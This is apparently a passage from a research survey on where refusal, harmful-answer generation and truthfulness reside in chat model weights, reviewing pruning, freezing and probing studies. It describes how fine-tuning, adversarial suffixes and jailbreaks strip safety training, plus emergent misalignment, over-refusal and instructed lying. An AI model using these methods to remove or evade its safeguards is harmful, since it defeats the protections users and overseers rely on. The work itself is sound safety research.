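In 2024 Wei and colleagues made the first major attempt to locate refusal with pruning scores. They wanted to explain why adversarial prompts can easily get around the safety training of chat models, and why fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can undo it even if the examples are harmless. They thought the reason might be that a small group of weights produced refusals and did little else. They concluded that refusal in Llama 2 chat models is largely separable from utility and depends on about 3 percent of the weights, or 2.5 percent of the "ranks" in a version of the method that looks for directions instead of weights. Those percentages depend partly on the cutoffs, so the comparisons that Wei and colleagues also ran are more informative.

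### Models, data and tests

The models were the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Meta had trained both extensively for safety and made their weights public.

For the refusal data, Wei and colleagues split AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions into 420 for computing scores and 100 for testing. They gave the 420 to the 7B model and collected 7,220 refusals, about 17 per instruction. One version of this dataset contains the whole reply, and the other contains only the opening judgment, such as "I am sorry". The utility data came from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public collection of ordinary instructions with answers. The researchers removed pairs that matched a list of sensitive phrases, which left 45,874 pairs.

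They measured safety by the failure rate, which they call the attack success rate. It is the share of the 100 test requests that the model does not refuse. A reply counts as a failure if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. They tested plain requests, requests with adversarial suffixes prepared in advance, and a setting in which they sampled several replies to each request and counted the request as a failure if any reply failed.

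Utility was the average accuracy on six standard tasks, all with a fixed set of possible answers.

| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 0.50 |
| RTE | decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.50 |
| WinoGrande | fill a blank with one of two options | 0.50 |
| HellaSwag | choose the most plausible ending | 0.25 |
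| ARC Challenge | answer a grade-school science question | about 0.25 |
| OpenBookQA | answer a science question that takes several steps | 0.25 |

Guessing would average about 0.375. The intact 7B model scored 0.58, so its score can fall by only about 0.2 before it reaches chance.

### From single weights to directions

Most of the experiments use SNIP scores and the set difference described earlier. The second version, ActSVD, analyzes a layer's output as a whole. For every token, a layer with 4,096 outputs produces a point in 4,096-dimensional space. On refusal data, some directions account for far more of the output than others, and singular value decomposition lists them in order of importance. Wei and colleagues call each direction, together with the part of the weight matrix that produces output along it, a rank. Ranks are a natural unit for studying fine-tuning because LoRA, a popular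 fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute and memory, changes each matrix only by a low-rank update.

High-ranking directions on refusals may also matter on ordinary text, so the method needs its own counterpart to the set difference. It uses an orthogonal projection:

ΔW = (I − Π_u)·Π_s·W

Here Π_s keeps only the part of the layer's output along the top refusal directions, and Π_u keeps only the part along the top directions for ordinary instructions. I is the identity matrix, so I − Π_u removes the part along the ordinary directions. The remainder, ΔW, is the part of the layer that the method attributes to refusal alone.

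For example, a layer with two output values might produce outputs along (0.6, 0.8) on refusals and along (1, 0) on ordinary text. The projection then splits a refusal output of (6, 8) into a refusal part, (0, 8), and a shared part, (6, 0).

The separation is imperfect because ΔW is also active on ordinary text, unless the two sets of directions were already at right angles. For example, an ordinary output of (10, 0) has a component of (3.6, 4.8) along the refusal direction, and the projection keeps (0, 4.8) of it. The formula guarantees only that ΔW never writes along the top ordinary directions, so one has to test whether a model can do without ΔW on ordinary tasks.

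### High scorers that matter to everything

Deleting the weights that score highest on refusal data, without the subtraction, ruins the model's general abilities. Wei and colleagues tried this with SNIP and Wanda. Refusal disappeared in the 7B model, but average accuracy fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Deleting only the top-ranked direction of each matrix lowered accuracy to 0.38. Both accuracies are at the level of guessing. Results for the 13B model were similar.

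A model that outputs gibberish provides no evidence about refusal. The scoring method hides this problem because it counts any output without a refusal phrase, including gibberish, as a failure to refuse.

With the set difference, scores computed on only the opening judgment of a refusal worked about as well as scores computed on the whole reply. Wei and colleagues conclude that the opening judgment is enough to find the weights. The result also suggests that the method mostly finds weights that produce the opening words of a refusal. The paper's test looks for similar phrases, so it can't distinguish weights that help the model recognize a harmful request from weights that help it say "I am sorry".

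### Why good probes were poor guides

Before pruning scores, researchers often located a behavior with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a component's activations. Wei and colleagues trained one linear probe for each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads to tell the 420 harmful instructions from 420 ordinary ones. On instructions held out from training, more than half of the probes had an accuracy above 0.95, and the lowest accuracy was 0.78. In the 13B model, which has 1,600 heads, about half of the probes exceeded 0.95, and the lowest accuracy was 0.74.

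They then deleted the heads whose probes best predicted harmfulness. At any given level of remaining accuracy on the six tasks, this reduced refusal less than deleting the weights chosen by the set difference, so refusal did not depend specifically on those heads.

So many heads scored near the top that the probe scores could hardly have ranked them usefully. Harmful and ordinary instructions differ in topic and vocabulary, so any component that carries information about vocabulary will support a good probe. To measure how much of a probe's success is unrelated to safety training, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, probed three chat models and the base models they were made from, which had no safety training. Most of what a probe detects was present before safety training, since the base models separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC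 of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models. A classifier given only which words occurred in a prompt reached about 0.84.

Recognizing harm and refusing may also be separate steps inside the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction in the activations for harmfulness and a different one for refusal. In one experiment, they followed harmless instructions with a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse when it is given the instruction alone. According to the paper's online summary, the harmfulness signal is clearest at the end of the user's instruction and the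 refusal signal at the end of the whole prompt. A probe trained to separate harmful from harmless instructions could therefore find the harmfulness signal but miss the refusal signal.

The comparison still does not isolate the effect of using pruning scores instead of probes. The probes covered whole attention heads, while the set difference could choose single weights anywhere in the model, including the MLP blocks. Some of its advantage may come from selecting smaller units or from having more of the model to choose from. Scoring whole heads with SNIP would have separated these explanations, as would training probes on MLP blocks, which Wei and colleagues suggest as future work.

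Their overlap measurements suggest that the restriction to attention heads may have mattered. For each layer of the 7B model, they took equal shares of the top-scoring weights for refusals and for ordinary instructions, then computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of 100 weights have 50 in common, the index is 50/150, or 0.33. The overlap was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers, and a similar comparison of the top directions from ActSVD showed the same pattern. If attention weights serve refusal and ordinary tasks alike, deleting a head will usually damage both.

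However, the sets will also overlap little if scores vary a lot from one sample of text to another, even when both samples come from the same source. Comparing two samples of ordinary instructions would show how much overlap to expect when behavior does not differ. Without that baseline, the lower index in MLP layers is only suggestive.

### Pruning the weights least important for refusal

Wei and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, removing the weights with the lowest scores on refusal data to see whether the model became safer. They compared the results with random deletion and repeated the runs with three random seeds.

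Deleting a random 10 percent of the 7B model's weights pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably reduced refusal. Deleting the lowest-scoring weights did much less harm. With up to 55 percent of its weights gone, the model still refused nearly all plain harmful requests, and it became slightly more robust to repeated sampling and adversarial suffixes. The 13B results were less consistent. Removing weights with low SNIP scores again helped slightly against repeated sampling, but removing those with low Wanda scores made the model less robust. The adversarial suffix test couldn't show an improvement in the 13B model, because the suffixes had been prepared on 7B models and never worked against the intact 13B model. Even in the 7B model, a fixed suffix might stop working simply because the model has changed.

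Wei and colleagues take the improvement as support for the scores, which is reasonable, since deleting weights by score preserved refusal far better than deleting them at random. They also take it as a sign that the low-scoring weights may have been undermining safety. This follows less easily, because SNIP uses absolute values, so a weight that pushed strongly against refusing would receive a high score. The lowest-scoring weights are the ones that hardly affect the probability of the refusals in either direction.

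Another explanation is that pruning on refusal data preserves what the model needs to refuse and damages other abilities, including the ability to answer harmful requests. If so, the pruned model should also refuse more harmless requests. The six utility tasks can't test this, because they only require choosing among given answers. The gain was small, but it is consistent with the calibration results for compressed models, in which pruning on refusals also tended to preserve refusals.

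### Freezing as a failed defense

If a known set of weights produces refusals, freezing those weights during fine-tuning might preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this on the 7B model by fine-tuning it on ordinary Alpaca examples while freezing a growing share of the weights, starting with those that scored highest on refusals. The table gives the failure rate on plain harmful requests.

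| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

With 100 training examples, freezing two-thirds of the model, more than twenty times the 3 percent said to be specific to refusal, lowered the failure rate only from 0.94 to 0.89. Freezing helped noticeably only with 10 examples, and it isn't clear that the choice of weights was the reason. A model with fewer trainable weights may learn less from ten examples wherever those weights are, and the table doesn't include a test that froze a random set of the same size.

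The two-weight network from earlier shows how a frozen component can become useless. Its loss is max(0, 1 − (a + b)), with a = b = 1. If a is frozen and training moves b to −1, the sum falls to 0 and the loss rises from 0 to 1, even though a has not changed. Deleting a set of weights tests whether the rest of the model can produce the behavior without them. Freezing those weights protects the behavior only if no change in the remaining weights can cancel their contribution, which a deletion test does not measure.

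This result also weakens the explanation Wei and colleagues set out to support, that safety breaks easily under fine-tuning because so few weights carry it. If fine-tuning damaged safety by changing those weights, freezing them should have prevented most of the damage. Wei and colleagues propose instead that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the existing safety mechanism, and does so easily because the mechanism is sparse. That may be right, but the freezing test can't confirm it, because the test measures only whether the model refuses, not what changed inside it.

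In 2026, Lee and colleagues looked for the layers where harmful fine-tuning damages refusal. They first used harmful fine-tuning to remove refusal from six chat models in four families. Then they copied activations from the intact version of each model into the damaged version, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusal returned. Finally, they repeated the fine-tuning with every layer up to that depth frozen. With 100 harmful examples, refusal still fell almost to zero in all six models. The depth at which they could restore it had moved above the frozen layers, which suggests that the damage had relocated, much as Wei and colleagues had guessed.

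When the training data contained only a few harmful examples, freezing the located layers preserved more refusal than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere, in all four models tested this way. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data might therefore freeze these layers to get some protection against harmful examples that slip in by accident, but someone who wants to remove refusal can train on more harmful examples.

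Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, cite two later papers in which freezing a safety region did preserve refusal, one using layers and the other using rows and columns of the weight matrices. Li, Su and colleagues suggest that other parts of a model may compensate for a frozen region. Lee and colleagues retested the published layer-based defense on four models and found it no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. The original evaluation used ordinary or backdoored training data, while Lee and colleagues used openly harmful examples. That difference can't explain the whole conflict, because freezing also failed in 2024 with Alpaca examples, which are ordinary. The experiments also differ in which models were used and which units were frozen.

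Some researchers have since moved from protecting fixed weights to protecting what the weights compute. *RefusalGuard* (2026), for instance, describes a fine-tuning method that keeps the internal representation of refusal stable while letting the weights change. This at least addresses the failure in the two-weight example, where the sum changes even though *a* stays the same.

### One model family, refusal phrases and a loose accuracy floor

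All the 2024 experiments used Llama 2 chat models. Wei and colleagues explain that few other public models had strong safety training at the time, and warn that models trained differently might behave differently. The 13B model is a partial check on the 7B results, since the two models share a developer and training recipe. Even so, their results for Wanda differed in the reverse experiment. Li and colleagues later ran the same scores on Mistral and Qwen models, but to test whether different datasets select the same weights, not whether refusal depends on those weights.

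*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested the phrase-based measure of refusal on 1,040 replies by Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct to AdvBench requests with adversarial suffixes. One of the researchers judged 48 replies to be real successes for the attack. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and wrongly counted another 27. It was wrong on 3 percent of all replies, but 40 percent of the successes it reported were false. Errors of this size hardly matter when a failure rate goes from near zero to near one, but they could matter a great deal for the slight improvements in the reverse experiment.

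Other checks disagree about how well phrase matching works, probably because models differ in how they decline:

- In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), it missed 41 of the 94 refusals among 200 replies from 32 models, mostly because the models declined indirectly.
- In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it agreed with human judges on 90.0 percent of replies, compared with 96.3 percent for a trained classifier.
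- *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends the method for models that refuse in set phrases, and notes that it is less reliable for base models, which do not.

Llama 2 chat models refuse in very regular language, so the intact models are a favorable case for phrase matching. But the experiments depend on scoring models after parts of them have been deleted or retrained, and these models may no longer refuse in the same words. Lee and colleagues saw this problem in their freezing runs. With freezing, the share of replies that a safety classifier rated harmless even though they contained no refusal phrase rose from 7 to 30 percent. Two-thirds of these replies included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing had therefore preserved some caution that phrase matching could not detect, and the 2024 table may understate the benefit of freezing for the same reason.

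The accuracy floor is the weakest part of the evidence for separability. Wei and colleagues treat a model as having reasonable utility if it averages above 0.5 on the six tasks. The intact 7B model scores about 0.205 above guessing, and a model at 0.5 scores 0.125 above it, so a model can lose 39 percent of its measured ability and still pass. For single weights, the 7B results behind the 3 percent figure are only slightly above this floor, at 0.51 to 0.53, so "largely separable" is generous. The phrase fits the rank version better, because accuracy stayed between 0.57 and 0.59. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the model could still give useful answers, write programs or hold a conversation after either version.

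Even a perfect separation would concern only refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, accepts that localized components support the idea that some refusal is modular, but cautions that this does not mean that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model. A model that has stopped refusing still needs the knowledge and skill to write the harmful answer, and in 2026 researchers also began using pruning scores to look for the weights behind that ability.

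## The production of harmful answers in aligned models

A chat model that refuses harmful requests is usually still able to answer them, so an attack that gets around the refusal can obtain a harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights behind that ability. They deleted about 0.0005 percent of each model's weights (some 40,000 in a model with 8 billion), and harmful answers became rarer and less useful even when the model could no longer refuse. They conclude that aligned models produce many kinds of harmful content through one small mechanism, largely separate from ordinary abilities. The experiments show fairly convincingly that the deleted weights matter, but the evidence that they form a single mechanism is weaker.

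### A score that keeps its sign

The method, called B-TAP, starts from the SNIP score but leaves out the absolute value:

signed score = w · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the negative log-probability of a harmful answer, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to give that answer. Setting a weight w to zero changes L by about −w · ∂L/∂w. If the score w · ∂L/∂w is negative, deleting the weight raises the loss, which means that the weight was helping to produce the harmful answer. If the score is positive, the weight was suppressing the answer, and deleting it would make the model more likely to give it.

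Wei and colleagues took the absolute value of each example's score before averaging, which hides this difference. Suppose three weights have the following scores on two harmful answers.

| Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Average of absolute values | Signed average | Average loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | rises by 0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | stays the same |
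| C | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.4 | +0.4 | falls by 0.4 |

Ranking the weights by absolute value puts B first, C second and A last. Deleting B and C would lower the average loss by 0.4 and make the harmful answers more likely. The signed average selects A, the only weight whose deletion makes both answers less likely.

To protect ordinary abilities, B-TAP uses the set difference. It deletes the weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers, except those in a preservation set, which score highest on ordinary instructions. Orgad and colleagues still use the absolute value of the score for the preservation set, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary tasks is worth keeping whether its score is positive or negative.

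The harmful data consisted of 412 AdvBench requests, with answers written by a version of the same model that could not refuse. The ordinary data were 412 Alpaca examples. Orgad and colleagues used another 100 AdvBench requests to choose the two cutoffs, looking for the pair that kept factual accuracy highest while bringing harmfulness close to zero. For the smallest of their three main models, they took the top 0.004 percent of weights on harmful answers and protected the top 0.07 percent on ordinary ones. The 2024 search for refusal weights did not include set differences with cutoffs below 0.1 percent, so comparing 0.0005 percent with the earlier 3 percent doesn't show that producing harmful answers takes fewer weights than refusing harmful requests.

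*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the set difference with a ranking of weights by a signed contrast between two kinds of instruction. Edits based on this ranking made five models more resistant to orders to lie than edits based on the set difference did.

### Harmful answers when the model cannot refuse

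The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct. The test requests came from HEx-PHI, a separate collection, and covered malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. An automated grader called StrongREJECT scored each reply from 0 to 1 for willingness to comply and for specific, relevant information. Unlike phrase matching, it gives gibberish a low score. The utility tests covered factual questions, mathematics, programming, instruction following and open-ended help, a much broader range than the six multiple-choice tasks of 2024.

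An aligned model refuses most harmful requests, so testing its ability to answer them requires bypassing refusal. Orgad and colleagues used a weaker bypass, which left the refusal mechanism in place, and a stronger one, which also disabled it. Under the stronger bypass, pruning cut harmfulness on the 100 AdvBench requests by 82 percent in Llama, 95 percent in the smaller Qwen model and 91 percent in the larger one. These figures are for the best cutoffs among those that lowered factual accuracy by no more than 0.05.

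The reduction was smaller on new requests with the cutoffs fixed in advance. On HEx-PHI, again with refusal disabled, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. A model that scores 0.46 is still clearly able to produce harmful content, so the AdvBench percentages overstate how completely the method removes this ability.

Results also varied across other attacks. Adversarial suffixes raised the intact Llama model's harmfulness to 0.28 but the pruned model's only to 0.002. One attack that combined translation with role-play lost more than 99 percent of its effect on all three models. Pruning lowered harmfulness under many-shot jailbreaking, which relies on very long prompts, by more than 90 percent in the Qwen models but only from 0.43 to 0.24 in Llama. The pruned Llama model did no better than the intact one when the prompt was about a sixteenth as long.

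The pruned models often answered harmful requests with fragments of refusals or with a single letter repeated many times. In the smaller Qwen model, the coherence of these replies fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, while coherence on trivia questions barely changed. So the harmfulness score partly reflects a breakdown in the model's writing on these topics.

### Random, next-ranked and factual weights

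As a first control, Orgad and colleagues instead deleted random weights from the same matrices, in the same numbers and with nearly the same distribution of magnitudes. Neither harmfulness nor utility changed noticeably. This shows that the choice of weights matters, but the control is easy to pass, because deleting 40,000 random weights out of 8 billion rarely has much effect.

The second, more demanding control keeps the top-scoring set and deletes the next set in the ranking. This also reduced harmfulness, but consistently by less than deleting the top set. The two deletions had similar effects under the weaker bypass, and the gap widened when the model could not refuse, especially in the Qwen models. In Llama, deleting the next-ranked set also damaged instruction following more. The signed score therefore puts the more important weights first even near the top of its ranking, where success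 at compression gives no evidence about the order. But weights below the cutoff also contribute to the model's ability to produce harm.

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether the same method could remove any ability without damaging others. They had each model answer 1,000 trivia questions, scored the weights on those answers and pruned as before. Factual accuracy and harmfulness fell roughly in proportion. They take this as evidence that harmful generation is special in being separable from other abilities, though they allow that other separable abilities may exist.

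Factual knowledge is a weak control for this comparison because a specific harmful answer usually needs facts. Damaging that knowledge should therefore lower harmfulness however compactly the model stores it. A narrow skill that harmful answers don't depend on, such as writing in a particular verse form, would make a better control.

The other problem comes from keeping the sign. A model's probabilities for all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so for every weight

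Σ p(answer) · ∂ log p(answer)/∂w = Σ ∂p(answer)/∂w = 0

The slopes average out to zero over answers sampled from the model being scored. The trivia answers came from that model, so their signed scores could have been largely noise. The harmful answers came from an altered version, so their slopes had no such reason to cancel. The cancellation is exact only if the model writes and scores the answers under the same conditions, which may not have been the case. Using reference answers to the trivia questions would have avoided the problem. Until someone runs the factual control that way, it is weak evidence that harmful generation is unusual.

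### Transfer from one type of harm to another

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different types of harm depend on separate weights. If each type had its own weights, pruning those found with malware requests should not affect hate speech. The researchers sorted the AdvBench requests by type, found weights using one type and tested the pruned model on another. They removed requests that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one type substantially reduced the others in all three models. The weight sets for different harms also overlapped more with one another than with the set for trivia.

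This is good evidence that answers to different harmful requests share some necessary weights. It is weaker evidence that those weights represent a general concept of harmfulness, because the harmful answers all came from the same kind of altered model and responded to the same style of request. The shared weights might support something simpler, such as continuing to comply with a kind of request the model has learned to refuse. One could test this by training a model to refuse a harmless topic and checking whether the same weights support answers about it.

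### Separability during training

Companies usually publish only the finished version of a model, which makes it hard to see when separability appears. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) also released the intermediate versions of their models in *Olmo 3*. The 7-billion-weight model first learned to predict text in three stages: general pretraining, midtraining on selected material such as mathematics and code, and an extension to longer documents. It then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trained it to imitate example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained it to favor the better of two answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers that met set criteria.

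Orgad and colleagues pruned the model after each stage and recorded the largest reduction in harmfulness that cost at most 0.05 in factual accuracy.

| Olmo 3 7B after | Reduction under weaker bypass | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 37% | – |
| Midtraining | 46% | – |
| Long-document training | 70% | – |
| SFT | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

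After SFT, pruning worked well mainly because it made the model refuse more. The share of replies with a refusal or a warning rose from 46 to 96 percent, and much of the benefit disappeared when refusal was disabled. After DPO, pruning also impaired the model's ability to write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues therefore suggest that alignment training first adds refusal as a barrier to harmful answers and later separates the ability to write them from other abilities.

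The size of the jump at DPO depends heavily on how much accuracy loss one accepts. The DPO model starts with a factual accuracy of only 0.44, so a loss of 0.05 is about 11 percent of its original accuracy. If the loss is limited to 10 percent of the original accuracy, the reductions with refusal disabled are 29 percent after SFT, 37 percent after DPO and 29 percent after reinforcement learning, and the jump almost disappears. With a limit of 20 percent, the reductions are 40, 94 and 96 percent, so the later versions are easier to separate only if one accepts a moderate loss.

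It is also unclear whether DPO itself made the difference. The model had already trained on safety examples during SFT. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 10,957 examples from one safety dataset in the SFT data and 2,203 from the same dataset in the DPO data. Other behavior also changed at the DPO stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the model's tendency toward sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of DPO from that of longer training or different data would require a controlled experiment.

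Results from other model families give partial support. Under the weaker bypass and the same limit of 0.05, pruning reduced harmfulness by 48 percent in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 92 percent in the chat version. In Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, the reduction dropped from 66 to 12 percent when the model could not refuse. But pruning reduced harmfulness by 94 percent even in the base version of Qwen2.5 14B. This model also refused often, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to refusals in its pretraining data. That explanation is plausible, but it means that "base" and "aligned" models are not clearly distinct. Model size also seems to matter. In the Qwen chat models, the method could not separate harmful generation from utility at 1.5 billion weights, did so with considerable loss of utility at 7 billion, and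 worked best at 14 and 32 billion.

### Producing, refusing, detecting and explaining harm

A model that can no longer write malware might still be able to recognize it. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking pruned models to judge whether a request was harmful and to explain why. The first four rows of the table come from tests under the weaker bypass, and the last three from tests without it.

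| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognized | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labeled harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Refusals when asked only to judge | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |
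| Refusals when asked only to explain | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

The pruned models clearly kept much of their knowledge about harm while losing most of their ability to produce harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues' phrase "largely preserved" is generous for Llama's ability to detect harmful requests, since the model labeled nearly a third of harmless requests as harmful. The knowledge would also be hard to reach in normal use, because the pruned models refused almost every request to explain a danger.

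Deleting refusal weights instead made harmful answers more frequent. Neuropsychologists call such a pattern a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. It is standard evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of a system. However, explaining why a request is harmful was not independent of refusing it. After Orgad and colleagues deleted refusal weights with the 2024 method, the score for Qwen's explanations fell from 5.0 to 2.4. The explanations were coherent but absurd. For example, Qwen wrote that a request about pirating software was harmful because "pirate software" is ambiguous. In Llama, they could not remove the ability to detect harmful requests without also ruining the model's factual accuracy and writing.

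Orgad and colleagues also point out that the weight sets for the four abilities barely overlap, with a Jaccard index below 0.033 for every pair. But low overlap does not show that the sets have different functions. The researchers used two methods to choose weights whose deletion suppresses refusal, and in Llama the two resulting sets overlapped by only 0.02 percent.

Refusal appears to depend on a narrow range of layers, while the weights for producing harm are few but spread through much of the model. Orgad and colleagues needed only the selected weights in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11 to 16 percent of the model, to suppress refusal about as well as they did with the full set. No such narrow range worked for harmful generation. Suppressing it required the selected weights from half of the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in the Qwen models.

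### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one area can make it misbehave in others, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One model that had learned to give risky financial advice responded to a bored user by suggesting street racing. Orgad and colleagues suspected that this happens because several kinds of bad behavior depend on the same weights, so training that changes those weights for one kind also affects the rest.

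The researchers used three datasets, which contained bad medical advice, dangerous suggestions about extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further prompts. They computed signed scores on those answers, used the scores to prune the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. The test consisted of eight open-ended questions. A reply counted as emergent misalignment if a judge model rated it as coherent but badly misaligned and it was unrelated to the topic of the training data.

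Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and removing weights found with one dataset usually worked about as well against fine-tuning on another. Deleting random weights of similar size did not help. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the training topic as readily as intact models, even on the prompts used to select the weights, so pruning had not simply blocked the training.

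Pruning might only have delayed the spread, though. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has nearly mastered the narrow task, and that stopping early can often prevent it. A pruned model could match an intact one on the narrow task and still be further from the point where the misbehavior spreads. Training the pruned models for longer would show whether the protection lasts.

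The weights behind emergent misalignment also seem to differ from those behind answers to harmful requests. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights behind harmful answers before fine-tuning, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally and by much less. So one mechanism may produce answers to different harmful requests while another spreads bad advice. The sharing found across types of harmful request can't by itself explain emergent misalignment.

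In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used a different method to find shared components. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on the same three topics and ranked its attention heads by how far each one shifted the model's activations toward misaligned answers. Three heads were among the top five for every topic. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those from the original model cut misaligned replies from 39 to 23 percent for medical advice, from 51 to 13 percent for finance and from 42 to 11 percent for sports. Random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The final test used only nine prompts, but it supports the idea that different kinds of bad advice rely on some of the same parts.

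Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the small set of questions, the judge and the thresholds. For example, Haseeb and Tahir required a coherence score of at least 70, while Orgad and colleagues required more than 50. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it varied with superficial features of the training data. These sensitivities matter more for absolute rates than for comparisons between pruned and intact models trained on the same data.

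### Over-refusal and relearning

Pruning moderately lowered scores on standard tests. Llama's factual accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.64, and its average on the multiple-choice reasoning tasks fell from 0.63 to 0.58. The second drop is around a fifth of the model's original margin over guessing. Among the utility tests, scores fell the most on instruction following.

Standard tests miss much of the damage to how models answer harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. Orgad and colleagues wrote a set of ordinary questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 2 to 70 percent. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller one now apologized first in 73 percent of its replies and the larger one in 46 percent.

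*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* found the same trade-off when removing many more weights. Deleting about 3 percent of the weights of Mistral 7B Instruct reduced unsafe replies from 22.8 to 1.2 percent but raised over-refusal from 22.7 to 46.0 percent. Some of the drop in unsafe replies probably came from stronger refusal, since Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmfulness only slightly in a later version of the same model once it was unable to refuse.

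The deleted weights were necessary only in part, since some harmful ability remained, and Orgad and colleagues did not test whether they are sufficient.

Fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' harmfulness, as measured by StrongREJECT. Many of the new answers had the format of a harmful reply but lacked usable detail. A second judge model, asked how much each answer would help a malicious user, rated the pruned models' answers lower than those of intact models with the same fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the protection from pruning, though unevenly. Afterwards, the pruned Llama model scored 0.04 for harmfulness, compared with 0.30 for the intact one, while the larger Qwen model scored 0.15, compared with 0.22. Orgad and colleagues present pruning as a way to study how models work, not as a defense ready for deployment.

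## Truthfulness: true-or-false signals in pruned models

Refusing and writing harmful answers are behaviors, so researchers can delete weights and check whether the behavior stops. Truthfulness is harder to study this way because papers use "truth", "honesty" and "lie detection" almost interchangeably. Most of the relevant work measures whether a probe can tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, which is only loosely connected to whether the model is honest.

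### Truth, honesty and probe accuracy

A statement is true if it matches the facts. A model is honest if it asserts only what it internally represents as true, so an honest model can still be wrong. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a practical definition of a lie: someone has instructed the model to deceive, and it gets something wrong that it otherwise answers correctly. The last condition rules out ignorance. Probe accuracy is the share of statements that a probe labels correctly. Often a researcher supplies the statements, so the model asserts nothing and can't be lying.

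A probe that labels such statements accurately can still be a poor lie detector. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on true and false statements about city locations and Spanish vocabulary. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B simple questions, with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets, and compared correct answers that broke this rule, such as "(13)", with wrong answers that followed it, such as "[11]". The probe had an AUC of 0.105, so it nearly always rated the wrong answer as truer. It had apparently learned to detect compliance with instructions, which usually goes together with truth. After the researchers added training examples with instructions to answer falsely, the AUC rose to 1.

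### Probes on a pruned Llama model

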